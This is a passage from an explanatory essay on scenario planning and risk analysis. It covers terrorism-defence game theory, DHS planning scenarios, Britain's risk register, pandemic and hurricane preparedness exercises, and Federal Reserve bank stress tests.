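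Past data can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox imagine records in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B. The terrorists know that their elite members carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary members most of the B attacks. Elite members succeeded in 50% of their A attacks and 91% of their B attacks, while ordinary members succeeded in 5% of their A attacks and 10% of their B attacks. B is therefore the easier attack for both groups. Defenders who trusted the totals and strengthened their protection against A would push the terrorists towards B and make them about twice as successful.

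### Two targets and one guard

In a simple example, terrorists will attack either a station worth 100 or a museum worth 60, and the defender has one guard, who can fully protect either site. If experts put the odds at 80% for the station and 20% for the museum, guarding the museum has an expected loss of 80 and guarding the station has an expected loss of 12. The defender therefore always guards the station. But terrorists who notice this will attack the museum, and the loss will be 60.

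The defender can do better by choosing the guard's location at random each day. If the guard is at the station with probability *p*, the expected loss is 100 × (1 − *p*) from an attack on the station and 60 × *p* from an attack on the museum. Both equal 37.5 when *p* is 100/160, or 62.5%.

| Guard's location | Expected loss with 80/20 odds | Expected loss with an observant attacker |
|---|---|---|
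| Always the station | 12 | 60 |
| Station 62.5% of the time | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Always the museum | 80 | 100 |

Knowing the 62.5% figure doesn't help terrorists as long as they can't see where the guard is on the day. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) notes that researchers at the University of Southern California have developed strategies that defenders must both randomise and announce.

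Randomising increases the loss by 25.5 if the experts' odds were right, and reduces it by 22.5 if the terrorists are watching. It is therefore the better choice if the defender thinks the chance that they are watching is more than about 53%. The defender may thus need a rough probability to justify using even a method that does without attack odds.

Adding a second guard would protect both places and remove the remaining loss of 37.5. If that guard costs 1 a year, it is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of an attack is above 1/37.5, or about 2.7%. The calculation used to place the first guard does not help decide whether to add a second, because it assumes an attack.

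### The replies

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett, von Winterfeldt and colleagues disputed the National Research Council's conclusion. Like Kaplan and Garrick, they treated probability as a state of knowledge, whether about terrorists or earthquakes, and argued that expected losses are a useful first indication of risk. Intelligence agencies watch terrorists' intentions and capabilities, so analysts can turn that information into probabilities and combine them with other models of terrorist behavior. Ezell later objected that the critics' toy examples did not show that the critics' own methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample can refute a general claim.

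Both points are fair. A counterexample shows that the formula can fail, but it doesn't supply a replacement that works for thousands of real targets. Still, to use probabilities for choosing defences, as Ezell and colleagues propose, experts must work out what the terrorists would see and how they would respond to each defence under consideration, then give new odds for it. In the example, 80/20 may be an excellent estimate before the guard is permanently posted at the station, but experts would need a new estimate for the situation afterwards.

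Adversarial risk analysis, proposed in 2009, tries to do that work explicitly. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes it as an alternative to game theory, which usually requires each side to know the other's beliefs and often leads to expensive defences against a perfectly ruthless opponent. The analyst takes only the defender's side. She describes her uncertainty about the attacker's aims, beliefs and resources, draws one possible attacker at random, and works out that attacker's best move. She repeats this thousands of times, and the share of simulated attackers who choose a target is the estimated probability of an attack on it. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) adds that the method needs fewer probability distributions than game theory with incomplete information (4 instead of 20 in a basic contest among five parties).

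When applied to the station and the museum, the method can output the 80/20 odds. Suppose the defender thinks there is an 80% chance that the terrorists want a symbolic target and value the station five times as much as the museum, and a 20% chance that they value the two places as the defender does. If the guard is at the station 80% of the time, those who want a symbolic target still attack the station and the others attack the museum. The expected loss is 25.6, compared with 37.5 before. If the guard is there 90% of the time, both kinds of terrorist prefer the museum, and the expected loss rises to 54.

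The improvement depends on whether the defender is right about the terrorists. If they all value the targets as the defender does, guarding the station 80% of the time has an expected loss of 48, worse than the 37.5 the defender could have had without guessing. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's choice is the hardest quantity to estimate. The analyst may be wrong about what the attacker wants or how the attacker decides. Real opponents may calculate carefully, follow a habit or choose at random.

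## 2001 to 2011: national planning scenarios and capabilities-based planning

In 2001, American military planners no longer knew which country they would have to fight, so they turned to capabilities-based planning, which means building abilities that would be useful against many possible threats. Terrorists' choice of targets is similarly hard to predict. DHS then borrowed the method for civilian emergencies and combined it with fifteen prescribed scenarios without probabilities.

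### Planning without a named enemy

In the 1990s the Department of Defense planned its forces around fighting two wars at once, against Iraq and North Korea. Its *Quadrennial Defense Review Report*, dated 30 September 2001, abandoned that approach. The department reasoned that it could not know who would threaten the United States decades later, but could anticipate how an enemy might fight.

Paul Davis of RAND, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, explained how to do capabilities-based planning in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002). By his definition, planners must prepare for a wide range of challenges within a budget, so they cannot ask for everything that might help.

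Davis considered it a mistake to contrast this method with "threat-based" planning, as people often do. He objected to relying on one or two "point scenarios", each with a fixed enemy, warning time and set of forces. This had worked during the Cold War because forces able to fight an opponent as varied as the Soviet Union could do most other things. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) also attributes the problem more to point scenarios than to the use of threats.

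Some critics still thought the method gave planners an excuse to stop studying real opponents. *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (USNI News, 2015) called the method "intellectually lazy". That criticism is fair of planners who list abstract abilities and stop there. Davis, however, wanted more scenarios, and his own list included a Chinese attack on Taiwan and a Russian invasion of the Baltic states.

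One of his examples is using aircraft to halt an armoured invasion within 100 km, roughly the depth of Kuwait. The outcome depends on how fast the invaders move, how many vehicles they must lose before they stop, how long their air defences hold out, and how many aircraft are available. The simplified version in the table ignores reinforcements and assumes each aircraft destroys eight vehicles a day once it can attack.

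| Circumstances | Invaders' advance, 100 aircraft | Invaders' advance, 200 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 35 km a day, 1,000 vehicles, air defences last 1 day | 79 km | 57 km |
| As above, but 70 km a day | 158 km | 114 km |
| As above, but 35 km a day and 3,000 vehicles | 166 km | 101 km |
| As in the first row, but air defences last 5 days | 219 km | 197 km |

In the first row, 100 aircraft wait a day and then take 1.25 days to destroy 1,000 vehicles, so the invaders advance for 2.25 days. A planner who considered only that row would conclude that 100 aircraft were enough. Doubling the fleet still misses the target in the other three rows, and makes little difference if the air defences last five days. The Pentagon might therefore do more good by spending its next billion dollars on suppressing air defences. The planner can see this without knowing how likely each row is.

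Davis suggested using a scorecard to choose between options and illustrated it with invented figures. Each option receives marks out of 10 for its usefulness in two classes of conflict, for managing the armed forces, and for deterring enemies and reassuring allies. Existing forces score 5. A package of small bombs raises the weighted score to 6.2 for $50 million, a gain of more than 20 points per billion dollars. A large package of command and surveillance systems raises it to 7.0 for $2 billion, a gain of 1 point per billion dollars.

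Davis did not think the probabilities of different wars could determine how much to buy. Some wars are unlikely because the United States is ready to fight them, so cutting forces could make them more likely. Senior officials have to choose the weights using their own judgment. But the example gives one class of conflict twice the weight of the other, and it is hard to see how an official could choose that ratio without some view of how likely each class is.

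### The fifteen scenarios

A presidential directive of December 2003 required DHS to set a national preparedness goal. The Homeland Security Council, a White House body, developed the national planning scenarios with a working group of officials from ten federal departments and several agencies. The government kept the scenarios confidential, but the Associated Press article *Security Report Outlines Terror Scenarios* (2005) reported that they had appeared by mistake on several states' public websites.

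Twelve of the scenarios were attacks: four chemical, four biological, and one each with a nuclear weapon, radioactive material, conventional explosives and computers. The others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. *The National Preparedness System* (Bea, 2005) lists the projected losses, which include no deaths from the cyberattack or the deliberate outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, 1,000 from the hurricane, 1,400 from the earthquake and 87,000 from the pandemic. The *National Planning Scenarios* (2006) projected hundreds of thousands of casualties from the nuclear explosion.

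The working group wanted the smallest set of credible events that would cover everything responders might have to do. It left out floods and industrial accidents because responders already had well-tested plans for them, or because another scenario would require the same abilities and more. It left out accidents at nuclear power plants because federal rules already required detailed emergency plans for them.

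Nobody ranked the fifteen scenarios by likelihood. DHS officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that they had focused on consequences because the probability of terrorism was so uncertain and because each state or city might rank the events differently (*DHS' Efforts to Enhance First Responders' All-Hazards Capabilities Continue to Evolve*, 2005). They didn't need a ranking at this stage, because a city would need the same ambulances and decontamination teams after a nerve gas attack whether the yearly chance of one had been 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

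### From a flu pandemic to a budget

DHS adapted its planning process from Davis's. For example, its pandemic scenario begins with an outbreak in China that spreads to other countries. In the United States, the pandemic kills 87,000 people, puts another 300,000 in hospital, and costs $70 billion to $160 billion.

Officials then listed the tasks each scenario would require. For the pandemic, these included giving out preventive drugs or vaccines (mass prophylaxis), keeping the public informed, supplying food and water, and planning for large numbers of dead. They combined the lists and removed duplicates to produce a Universal Task List of more than 1,600 tasks. About 300 were critical, meaning that if nobody did them, people would die or suffer serious harm, or the response would fail.

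Next, DHS grouped the critical tasks into 36 target capabilities, including mass prophylaxis. The desired outcome for mass prophylaxis was to reach the whole affected population in time to prevent deaths and injuries. A town did not have to have every capability itself and could rely on neighbours or the federal government for some of them. DHS planned to set different capability levels for places of different size and risk.

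The last step was to fund preparedness. In April 2005 DHS made mass prophylaxis, together with hospitals' ability to treat a surge of patients, one of seven national priorities. Congress had provided about $3.3 billion in grants for local responders that year, of which about $2.4 billion was in three programmes explicitly for terrorism. A health department could in principle use this money to prepare for an anthrax attack and then use the same supplies against influenza, but the scenario did not determine how much it should spend. DHS had described the capabilities in general terms, and the GAO had difficulty assessing what the grants had achieved because there were no comparable standards for responders' performance.

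### Too much terrorism, and no priorities

Many local officials thought the programme neglected ordinary disasters. Between 2001 and 2005, annual grants aimed at terrorism rose from $130 million to almost $2.4 billion, while grants for all hazards rose from $103 million to $960 million. The GAO interviewed officials from 69 fire, police, health and other departments in ten states. Of the 39 departments that answered when asked whether federal training, exercises and grants covered all hazards, 31 said no. The GAO did not choose the departments at random, so the result may not hold for the whole country. It published its report in July 2005, seven weeks before Hurricane Katrina. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) later suggested that the complaints had foreshadowed the government's response to the hurricane.

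DHS had a reasonable defence for emphasising terrorism, since Congress had told it to and local responders already had long experience of floods and fires. The GAO also found that 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to every kind of disaster. One expert described the response at the Pentagon on 11 September as five familiar jobs done together: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control. The other six capabilities mostly concerned intelligence and investigation, which can prevent terrorist attacks but not natural disasters.

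This overlap also reduced the danger of preparing only for the events on the list. DHS officials estimated that about 80% of the tasks would be needed in any of the fifteen scenarios. The introduction to the scenarios allowed agencies to write others, but Bea noted that the 2005 grant rules required exercises under some programmes to be about terrorism.

DHS also departed from Davis's method by using what were largely point scenarios. Davis would have varied the circumstances of each event, whereas each DHS scenario had one main version, which local planners could adapt. According to the nuclear scenario, telling people in the path of the fallout whether to shelter or leave would probably save the most lives. Yet its casualty model assumed that nobody exposed to fallout sheltered or left during the first 96 hours, because the software could not represent such movements. To estimate how many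 lives good advice would save, someone would have to model the same explosion again with different responses.

The lack of priorities was a more serious fault. The GAO pointed out that DHS had chosen the scenarios without regard to their probability, and that it was unclear how the department would decide which gaps to fill first. Omitting floods because hurricanes require similar capabilities makes sense when listing capabilities, but it doesn't show how often they will be needed. Planners also could not safely rank capabilities by the number of scenarios that required them, because chemical attacks, with four scenarios, would count four times as much as hurricanes, with one. DHS planned to develop a method for ranking investments by population, important infrastructure and other risk factors, but did not expect it to be fully working before October 2008.

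### Likelihood returns in 2011

In 2011 President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 8 replaced the 2003 directive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System*, the new directive was also meant to meet many requirements of a law Congress passed after Hurricane Katrina. DHS had to assess risks to the whole country and use the results to decide where it needed capabilities and how good they should be.

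DHS's *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2011) defined risk by the likelihood of an event and its consequences. This brought likelihood back into planning for the kind of severe events that the fifteen scenarios had covered. The new system still prepared for many hazards at once. *Presidential Policy Directive PPD/8* (2012), a DHS briefing on the changes, said that the assessment had confirmed the need for that approach. Officials set a list of core capabilities, with performance thresholds to guide spending. States and cities had their own version of the assessment, the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment.

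The Heritage Foundation's *Two Steps Backward* complained that the Obama administration was wasting resources by starting again instead of building on the earlier scenarios. Much of the earlier work was reusable, since a list of tasks does not go out of date when the directive changes. But more work on the same fifteen scenarios would have answered the GAO's question about priorities only if someone had also estimated how likely each scenario was.

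### Britain's reasonable worst case

Britain's National Risk Register pairs each "reasonable worst-case scenario" with a likelihood rating. According to a method document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), every risk must have such a scenario because departments write their own, and officials might otherwise compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. Each scenario must be challenging but plausible, and departments must base it on evidence such as intelligence reports or past events.

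The rule leaves departments some freedom in choosing which version of an event to assess. Suppose there is a 20% chance over five years of a flood that damages at least 1,000 homes, and a 1% chance of one that damages at least 100,000. Both are points on the same exceedance curve, but depending on which it chose, a department would report either a fairly likely event with moderate damage or a rare catastrophe. Outside experts challenge the assessments, which should limit this problem, but a likelihood rating still applies only to the version assessed, not to floods in general.

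The ratings are also easy to misread. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the register takes its percentages from a scale used by British intelligence analysts, on which 5–25% means "highly unlikely". The register rates natural hazards over five years but malicious acts over two, so a flood and a terrorist attack with the same rating can have quite different chances of happening next year. If the chance is the same every year, a 5–25% rating works out to about 1–6% a year for the flood and about 2.5–13% a year for the attack.

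The UK government has revised its National Risk Register several times since first publishing it in 2008. It took the 2023 edition directly from the classified assessment completed the year before. In that edition, the Cabinet Office listed 89 risks in nine groups and reminded readers that the scenarios are not predictions. The *National Risk Register* (2023) also had a section on the capabilities needed for a response, which is missing from the methodology chapter of the *National Risk Register* (2025). In July 2026, the UK government (2026) said it now updates its risk assessments "dynamically".

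The latest register appeared on 14 July 2026. According to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), it rates a pandemic and a failure of the water supply as the most severe risks, both with high likelihood and potentially catastrophic impact. Since Covid-19, the UK government has described the next pandemic as coming from a pathogen not yet identified, which should discourage planners from preparing only for influenza.

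Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists new scenarios for cyberattacks on digital infrastructure, water systems and the police, and for a mass computer failure not caused by an attack. Officials can write such a scenario as soon as they recognise the danger, but they have far less historical evidence for rating the likelihood of a crippling attack on police computers than that of a flood.

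## 2001 to 2020: preparedness exercises and the disasters that followed

In a preparedness exercise, people act out or talk through a prescribed scenario. The simplest kind is a tabletop exercise, in which officials discuss what they would do as events unfold. Between 2004 and 2019, the United States, Britain and South Korea all ran exercises that resembled a later disaster, so one can compare what officials learned from the exercise with what they did during the disaster.

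A response can go badly after an exercise because officials rehearsed the wrong event, didn't act on the lessons from rehearsing the right one, or carried out a plan that didn't work. A government that rehearsed the wrong event needs a wider range of scenarios, but one that hasn't finished the work from its last exercise would gain little from them. The House select committee that investigated Hurricane Katrina drew part of this distinction in its *Executive Summary of Findings*. It called Katrina primarily a failure of initiative, whereas the 9/11 Commission had called the most important failure before the September 11 attacks one of imagination.

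### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

In September 1998 Hurricane Georges headed for Louisiana and veered away at the last moment. State emergency planners then sought federal money to plan for a direct hit on New Orleans. According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate report *Hurricane Katrina*, they applied to FEMA in August 2000 and got no reply. Money for an exercise arrived only in 2004, and they had to spend it by the end of September. They had too little time to write a plan and then test it, as planners normally do, so they held the exercise first and wrote the plan from the results.

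More than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies and voluntary groups took part in the Hurricane Pam exercise in July 2004. The scenario was a slow-moving Category 3 hurricane. FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) described winds of 120 mph, water pouring over the levees, and more than a million people leaving their homes. The planners expected 67,000 deaths, with hundreds of thousands stranded and hospital generators running out of fuel.

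FEMA had found the original proposal too expensive, so state officials cut six topics, including evacuation before the storm, which they reasoned existing plans already covered. The cut was sensible if those plans were good, but about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport of their own. At a US Senate hearing after Katrina, senators asked whether the Pam exercise had led FEMA to believe that Louisiana had evacuation under control.

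FEMA postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel expenses. Officials discussed transport in July 2005 and concluded that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be in place 50 hours before a hurricane arrived. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. No level of government arranged the buses, and a contractor delivered the draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina struck. Officials clearly failed to act on the lesson, but acting on it might not have been enough, since a FEMA transport supervisor at the workshop had suggested 5,000 buses a day.

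Officials did use other parts of the unfinished plan. Rescue crews followed a "lily pad" method, taking people from flooded areas to the nearest dry ground, where somebody else was supposed to collect them for medical screening. The crews rescued thousands as planned, but the pickups failed, largely for lack of buses, and many people waited for days without food or water.

FEMA's supplies are a better example of a plan that failed even though officials carried it out. According to the Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative*, FEMA positioned more than 11 million litres of water and almost 6 million meals in and near the region before the storm, as part of the largest such operation in its history. Louisiana had said it was satisfied with the supplies, but the Select Committee judged them clearly insufficient for a catastrophe of this size.

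### Britain's separate plans for influenza and coronaviruses

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had written two reasonable worst-case scenarios for infectious diseases. One was an influenza pandemic. The other, based on the 2002–2003 SARS coronavirus outbreak, was a new disease that would not spread widely enough to become a pandemic. The table gives the UK deaths officials assumed in each.

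| Risk assessment | Influenza pandemic | Other new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Official figures put UK deaths involving Covid-19 at more than 225,000 by June 2023, despite lockdowns and vaccines. This is well below the influenza figure, but a country ready for the influenza scenario would not necessarily have been ready for Covid-19, because the two scenarios led to different preparations. The government's 2011 influenza strategy assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, and aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. Officials planned to trace patients' contacts only in small outbreaks. NHS England's programme for dangerous airborne diseases routinely provided eight beds. No exercise in the UK rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

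Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that planning to live with a pandemic's effects instead of preventing them was a much bigger error than choosing influenza as the disease to plan for. He had been responsible for the strategy since 2018, so he had a reason to blame its doctrine. But he is probably right, because Britain would also have lacked mass testing in a severe influenza pandemic.

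Two exercises in 2016 show how separate the plans were. Davies (2016), then England's chief medical officer, commissioned Exercise Alice after South Korea had an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus. Health officials held it in London on one day in February. Their scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. They discussed how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people, and whether Britain could isolate people in hotels.

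The organisers of Alice listed 12 actions, including developing a MERS test with a plan to scale it up, writing a briefing paper on the Korean outbreak, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone. Its most senior official told Hallett that the department had partly completed some of them, but nobody wrote the Korean paper. The Local Government Association, whose members would have had to help run any quarantine, did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

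Exercise Cygnus, held over three days that October, involved more than 950 people from national government, the health service, prisons and eight of the 42 local emergency planning groups. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. In an evaluation that the inquiry later published, Public Health England (2023) judged that the command structures were a sound basis for a response but the plans and capability were insufficient. One of the evaluation's 22 lessons concerned the support that care homes and other social services would need if hospitals moved patients out to free beds.

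By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete. That October, according to Parallel Parliament (2020), the government told Parliament that it had acted on all 22. Both statements can be true if "acted on" includes starting work. The finished work included a draft pandemic influenza bill, which officials could adapt quickly when Covid-19 came. Plans for expanding social care were unfinished.

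The committee in charge of the lessons did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, partly because its staff were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. It had already missed its own deadline of early 2018. Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister, argued that the Brexit work had made the country "match fit", since the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and learned more about how medicines reached Britain. Some abilities built for one emergency do carry over to another, as capabilities-based planners expect, but nobody had designed a system for mass testing, and the extra staff couldn't supply one.

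Officials carried out the plan for protective equipment, but with poor results. Britain had stockpiled the equipment, and the Department of Health's senior official said it never ran out nationally. Some places still ran short, which Hancock blamed on difficulty getting supplies out of the stockpile quickly.

Hallett recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with findings published within three months and an action plan within six. Those deadlines would make it harder to leave actions unassigned, as happened after Alice. She also agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering that officials should plan for a range of scenarios and give less weight to likelihood. That would have kept a coronavirus pandemic on the list. This approach is less helpful when a small staff has too many scenarios to prepare for, as Katharine Hammond, then head of the government's emergency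 planning secretariat, said hers did. In 2019 her staff put a no-deal Brexit, which had a set date, ahead of a pandemic. They knew from Cygnus that social care wasn't ready for a pandemic, but they didn't know how soon one would come.

### Crimson Contagion

The US government held its exercise much closer to the pandemic, from 13 to 16 August 2019. Officials from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals responded to an imaginary new strain of bird flu. In the scenario, HuffPost reported, the disease began in China and international tourists spread it. By the time officials declared a pandemic, 47 days after the first outbreak, they expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

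The Department of Health and Human Services' *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that the department was supposed to lead the response but had no means of giving tasks to other departments. It would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines, protective equipment and other medical supplies. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and other countries would be competing for the same imports. States didn't know how to request federal supplies, and participants were confused when states closed schools at different times.

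Although the exercise was about influenza, most of these findings, including the shortages, would apply to any severe respiratory pandemic. The choice of influenza therefore did less harm here than in Britain, where it helped to keep mass testing and contact tracing out of the plans.

HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the exercise's lessons. But the official in charge signed the report's covering message on 9 December 2019, a few weeks before the world learned of the new virus, and nobody could have built a domestic mask industry by March. The critics have a stronger case about the preceding years, because the official wrote that the exercise had "confirmed" gaps in preparedness, which suggests that the department already knew about at least some of them.

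### South Korea's unknown pneumonia

On 17 December 2019, about two dozen South Korean specialists discussed a scenario in which a family returns from China with pneumonia, after cases of an unidentified disease there. The disease soon spreads to the family's colleagues and to medical workers. The Japan Times (2020) reported that the team developed a procedure for finding the pathogen and its origin, and that one of its experts said this work led directly to tools South Korea used against the coronavirus. The country detected its first imported case on 20 January 2020.

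The exercise is unlikely to be the main reason testing expanded so quickly. After its MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea had built up isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories. A laboratory task force had been preparing for unknown diseases since 2018, and had sorted them into five groups by symptoms to work through the likely causes of each. On 27 January 2020, health officials met representatives of more than 20 medical companies at Seoul's main railway station (Hwang, 2020, *Ten decisive scenes in the COVID-19 epidemic of South Korea*). The officials promised emergency authorisation for tests, according to China Daily (2020), and announced the first approval on 4 February.

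A day of discussion may well have saved the laboratory time in identifying the virus. Producing tests in large numbers also required companies, laboratories and a regulator willing to move fast, and most of that came from the years of work after MERS. The expert's account is useful evidence of what the team did, but a participant is not well placed to judge how the country would have managed without the exercise.

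South Korea's better start against Covid-19 than Britain's suggests, but doesn't show, that it ran better exercises. Officials in both countries were responding to the same MERS outbreak, but it had happened in South Korea, which gave the government there a stronger reason to spend money on preparing for another.

### Foresight and coincidence

People remember exercises that resembled a disaster and forget the rest. Suppose a hypothetical country runs 40 exercises in a decade, and each has a 5% chance of closely resembling a later disaster. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one match is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The country will probably have an exercise that seems to have predicted a disaster, even if its planners have no special foresight. Judging their foresight would require looking at all 40 scenarios.

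How closely an exercise seems to resemble a later disaster also depends on which details people choose afterwards. The pandemic in Crimson Contagion began in China, but that detail took little foresight, because SARS and the pandemic among the Department of Homeland Security's fifteen planning scenarios also began there. Pam is famous for predicting Katrina, and two days before landfall FEMA warned in briefing slides that the real storm would be worse than the exercise. Katrina flooded the city and stranded thousands, as in the scenario, but it killed fewer than 2,000 people, compared with 67,000 in Pam.

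Hindsight affects the lessons too. After Covid-19, the warning about social care stands out from the other 21 lessons of Cygnus, but it would have been less conspicuous to a minister reading the list in 2017. One expert told Hallett in 2023 that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020, but documents from before the pandemic are better evidence than a judgement made afterwards. The World Health Organization had SARS and MERS on its list of research priorities in 2017, and the next year added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen. British exercises after SARS, in 2003 and 2004, had already pointed to the need for contact tracing, quarantine and protective equipment.

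Hallett therefore had good reason to call a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. She also accepted two experts' view that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an outbreak of an unknown pathogen on that scale.

It is harder to establish whether exercises improve real responses, because nobody can observe how New Orleans would have responded to Katrina without Pam. Researchers could compare the eight local groups that took part in Cygnus with the 34 that did not, but the eight may have been better prepared to begin with, and all 42 depended on the same national testing system when Covid-19 came. Choosing participants at random would make the comparison fairer, but researchers would then have to wait for an emergency to affect both groups, which could take decades for a rare catastrophe.

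Asking participants what they learned is easier than measuring how well they respond to a real outbreak. *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings* describes an exercise in Toronto in October 2022 for staff of care homes and similar residences. Participants completed a 12-item questionnaire before and after, rating on a five-point scale how much they thought they knew and how prepared they felt. The questionnaire alone can't show whether the staff handled the next outbreak better, and an exercise that made them overconfident could also raise their scores. Care homes have influenza outbreaks often enough for researchers to compare infections or response times as well.

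Louisiana's planners refined their medical screening centres at a workshop on 23 and 24 August 2005, and within days rescuers used such centres for Katrina's survivors. This is good evidence that the exercise affected the response, though it doesn't show how many lives the centres saved. Some findings can be confirmed without a disaster. New Orleans lacked qualified bus drivers in July 2005, and would still have lacked them if Katrina had turned away as Georges did.

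## Since 2009: supervisory stress tests of banks

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, stress-tests large American banks every year, a practice that grew out of an emergency measure in 2009. The result determines how much capital a bank must hold, so the bank cannot shelve it the way officials can shelve the findings of an emergency exercise, as Britain's health department largely did after Exercise Alice. The tests' record is also easier to check, since banks fail more often than pandemics occur.

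A bank's capital is its assets minus its debts, and it belongs to the shareholders. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with plenty of capital can absorb many bad loans and still repay its depositors.

### From a recession to a capital requirement

Regulators measure capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the main weights as 0% for US Treasury bonds, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most corporate loans.

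Suppose a bank owns $20 billion of Treasury bonds, $40 billion of mortgages and $40 billion of corporate loans. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 20 + 40 = $60 billion. If it owes $92.8 billion to depositors and other lenders, its capital is $7.2 billion, or 12% of risk-weighted assets.

The Fed starts by writing a scenario of a severe recession that lasts a little over two years. Unemployment rises to at least 10%, while house prices, commercial property prices, share prices and interest rates fall. The Fed's models convert these conditions into loss rates for each type of loan and a forecast of the bank's income. The table uses invented loss rates and ignores tax.

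| Step | Amount | Share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | $7.2bn | 12.0% |
| Mortgage losses (2% of $40bn) | −$0.8bn | −1.3% |
| Corporate loan losses (7% of $40bn) | −$2.8bn | −4.7% |
| Income before loan losses | +$2.1bn | +3.5% |
| Capital at the lowest point | $5.7bn | 9.5% |

The minimum is 4.5%, so this bank would survive the recession easily. The Fed uses the same result to set a requirement for normal times. It adds the fall in the ratio, 2.5 points, to a year of planned dividends, say 0.5 points. The sum is the bank's stress capital buffer, which cannot be less than 2.5%. This bank's buffer is 3%, so it must hold 4.5% + 3% = 7.5%. A bank that began the recession with 7.5% would end it at the minimum. If its ratio drops below 7.5%, the rules restrict its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. Eight banks that regulators class as important to the global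 financial system must also hold a surcharge.

No step of the test requires an estimate of the recession's probability, although choosing its severity involves a judgement about what is plausible. Lloyd's, by contrast, needs a frequency for its Manhattan bomb scenario before it can use the scenario to set capital. The Fed doesn't need one because it uses a single recession to represent most of the things that could go wrong, so the quality of the test depends on how well the recession represents them.

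### The 2009 test

By early 2009 investors could not tell how much the largest American banks would lose on mortgages, and the banks could not give them convincing estimates. Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, worked at the Treasury during the crisis and recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that investors therefore assumed the worst. Regulators started reviewing the 19 largest bank holding companies in late February and published the results on 7 May, according to *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), a speech that Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, gave at a conference a few days later.

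The scenario was a deeper and longer recession than forecasters expected. In some respects the economy soon did worse.

| | Stress scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Average unemployment, 2009 | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| Average unemployment, 2010 | 10.3% | 9.6% |
| Economic growth, 2009 | −3.3% | about −2.6% |
| Economic growth, 2010 | +0.5% | about +2.7% |
| House prices, 2009 | −22% | a fall of less than 5% |

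The regulators projected that the 19 banks could lose about $600 billion by the end of 2010. The main requirement for passing was common equity, the most basic form of capital, equal to at least 4% of risk-weighted assets. The Federal Reserve's report on the results, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), explained that the aim was a buffer large enough for banks to absorb losses and keep lending. Ten banks had six months to raise a total of $75 billion, almost half of which Bank of America needed. Nine raised the money from private investors, and the car lender GMAC got additional capital from the Treasury.

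Bank shares recovered after the announcement, and the price of insurance against a large bank's default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis. House prices fell far less in 2009 and 2010 than the regulators had assumed, so those years don't show whether $75 billion would have been enough in the full scenario.

Public money was a large reason investors believed the results. A regulator with no money to offer has a motive to hide a shortfall, since announcing one could start a run on the bank. Investors know this, so they have little reason to trust a good result. In 2009 the Treasury stood ready to supply capital to any of the 19 banks that could not raise it privately, so regulators could publish bad news without causing a collapse, and lenders had less reason to abandon a bank that had done badly. Barr agrees that the government's backing "played a big role". The Fed and the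 deposit insurer were also supporting the banks in other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery the test produced.

### Institutions that passed and then needed rescue

The United States had already tried using a stress test to set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, companies that Congress created to support the mortgage market. From 2002 their regulator, OFHEO, tested them against a long period of falling house prices and large movements in interest rates. OFHEO still rated both as adequately capitalised in the summer of 2008. The government took control of them that September and eventually put in about $190 billion.

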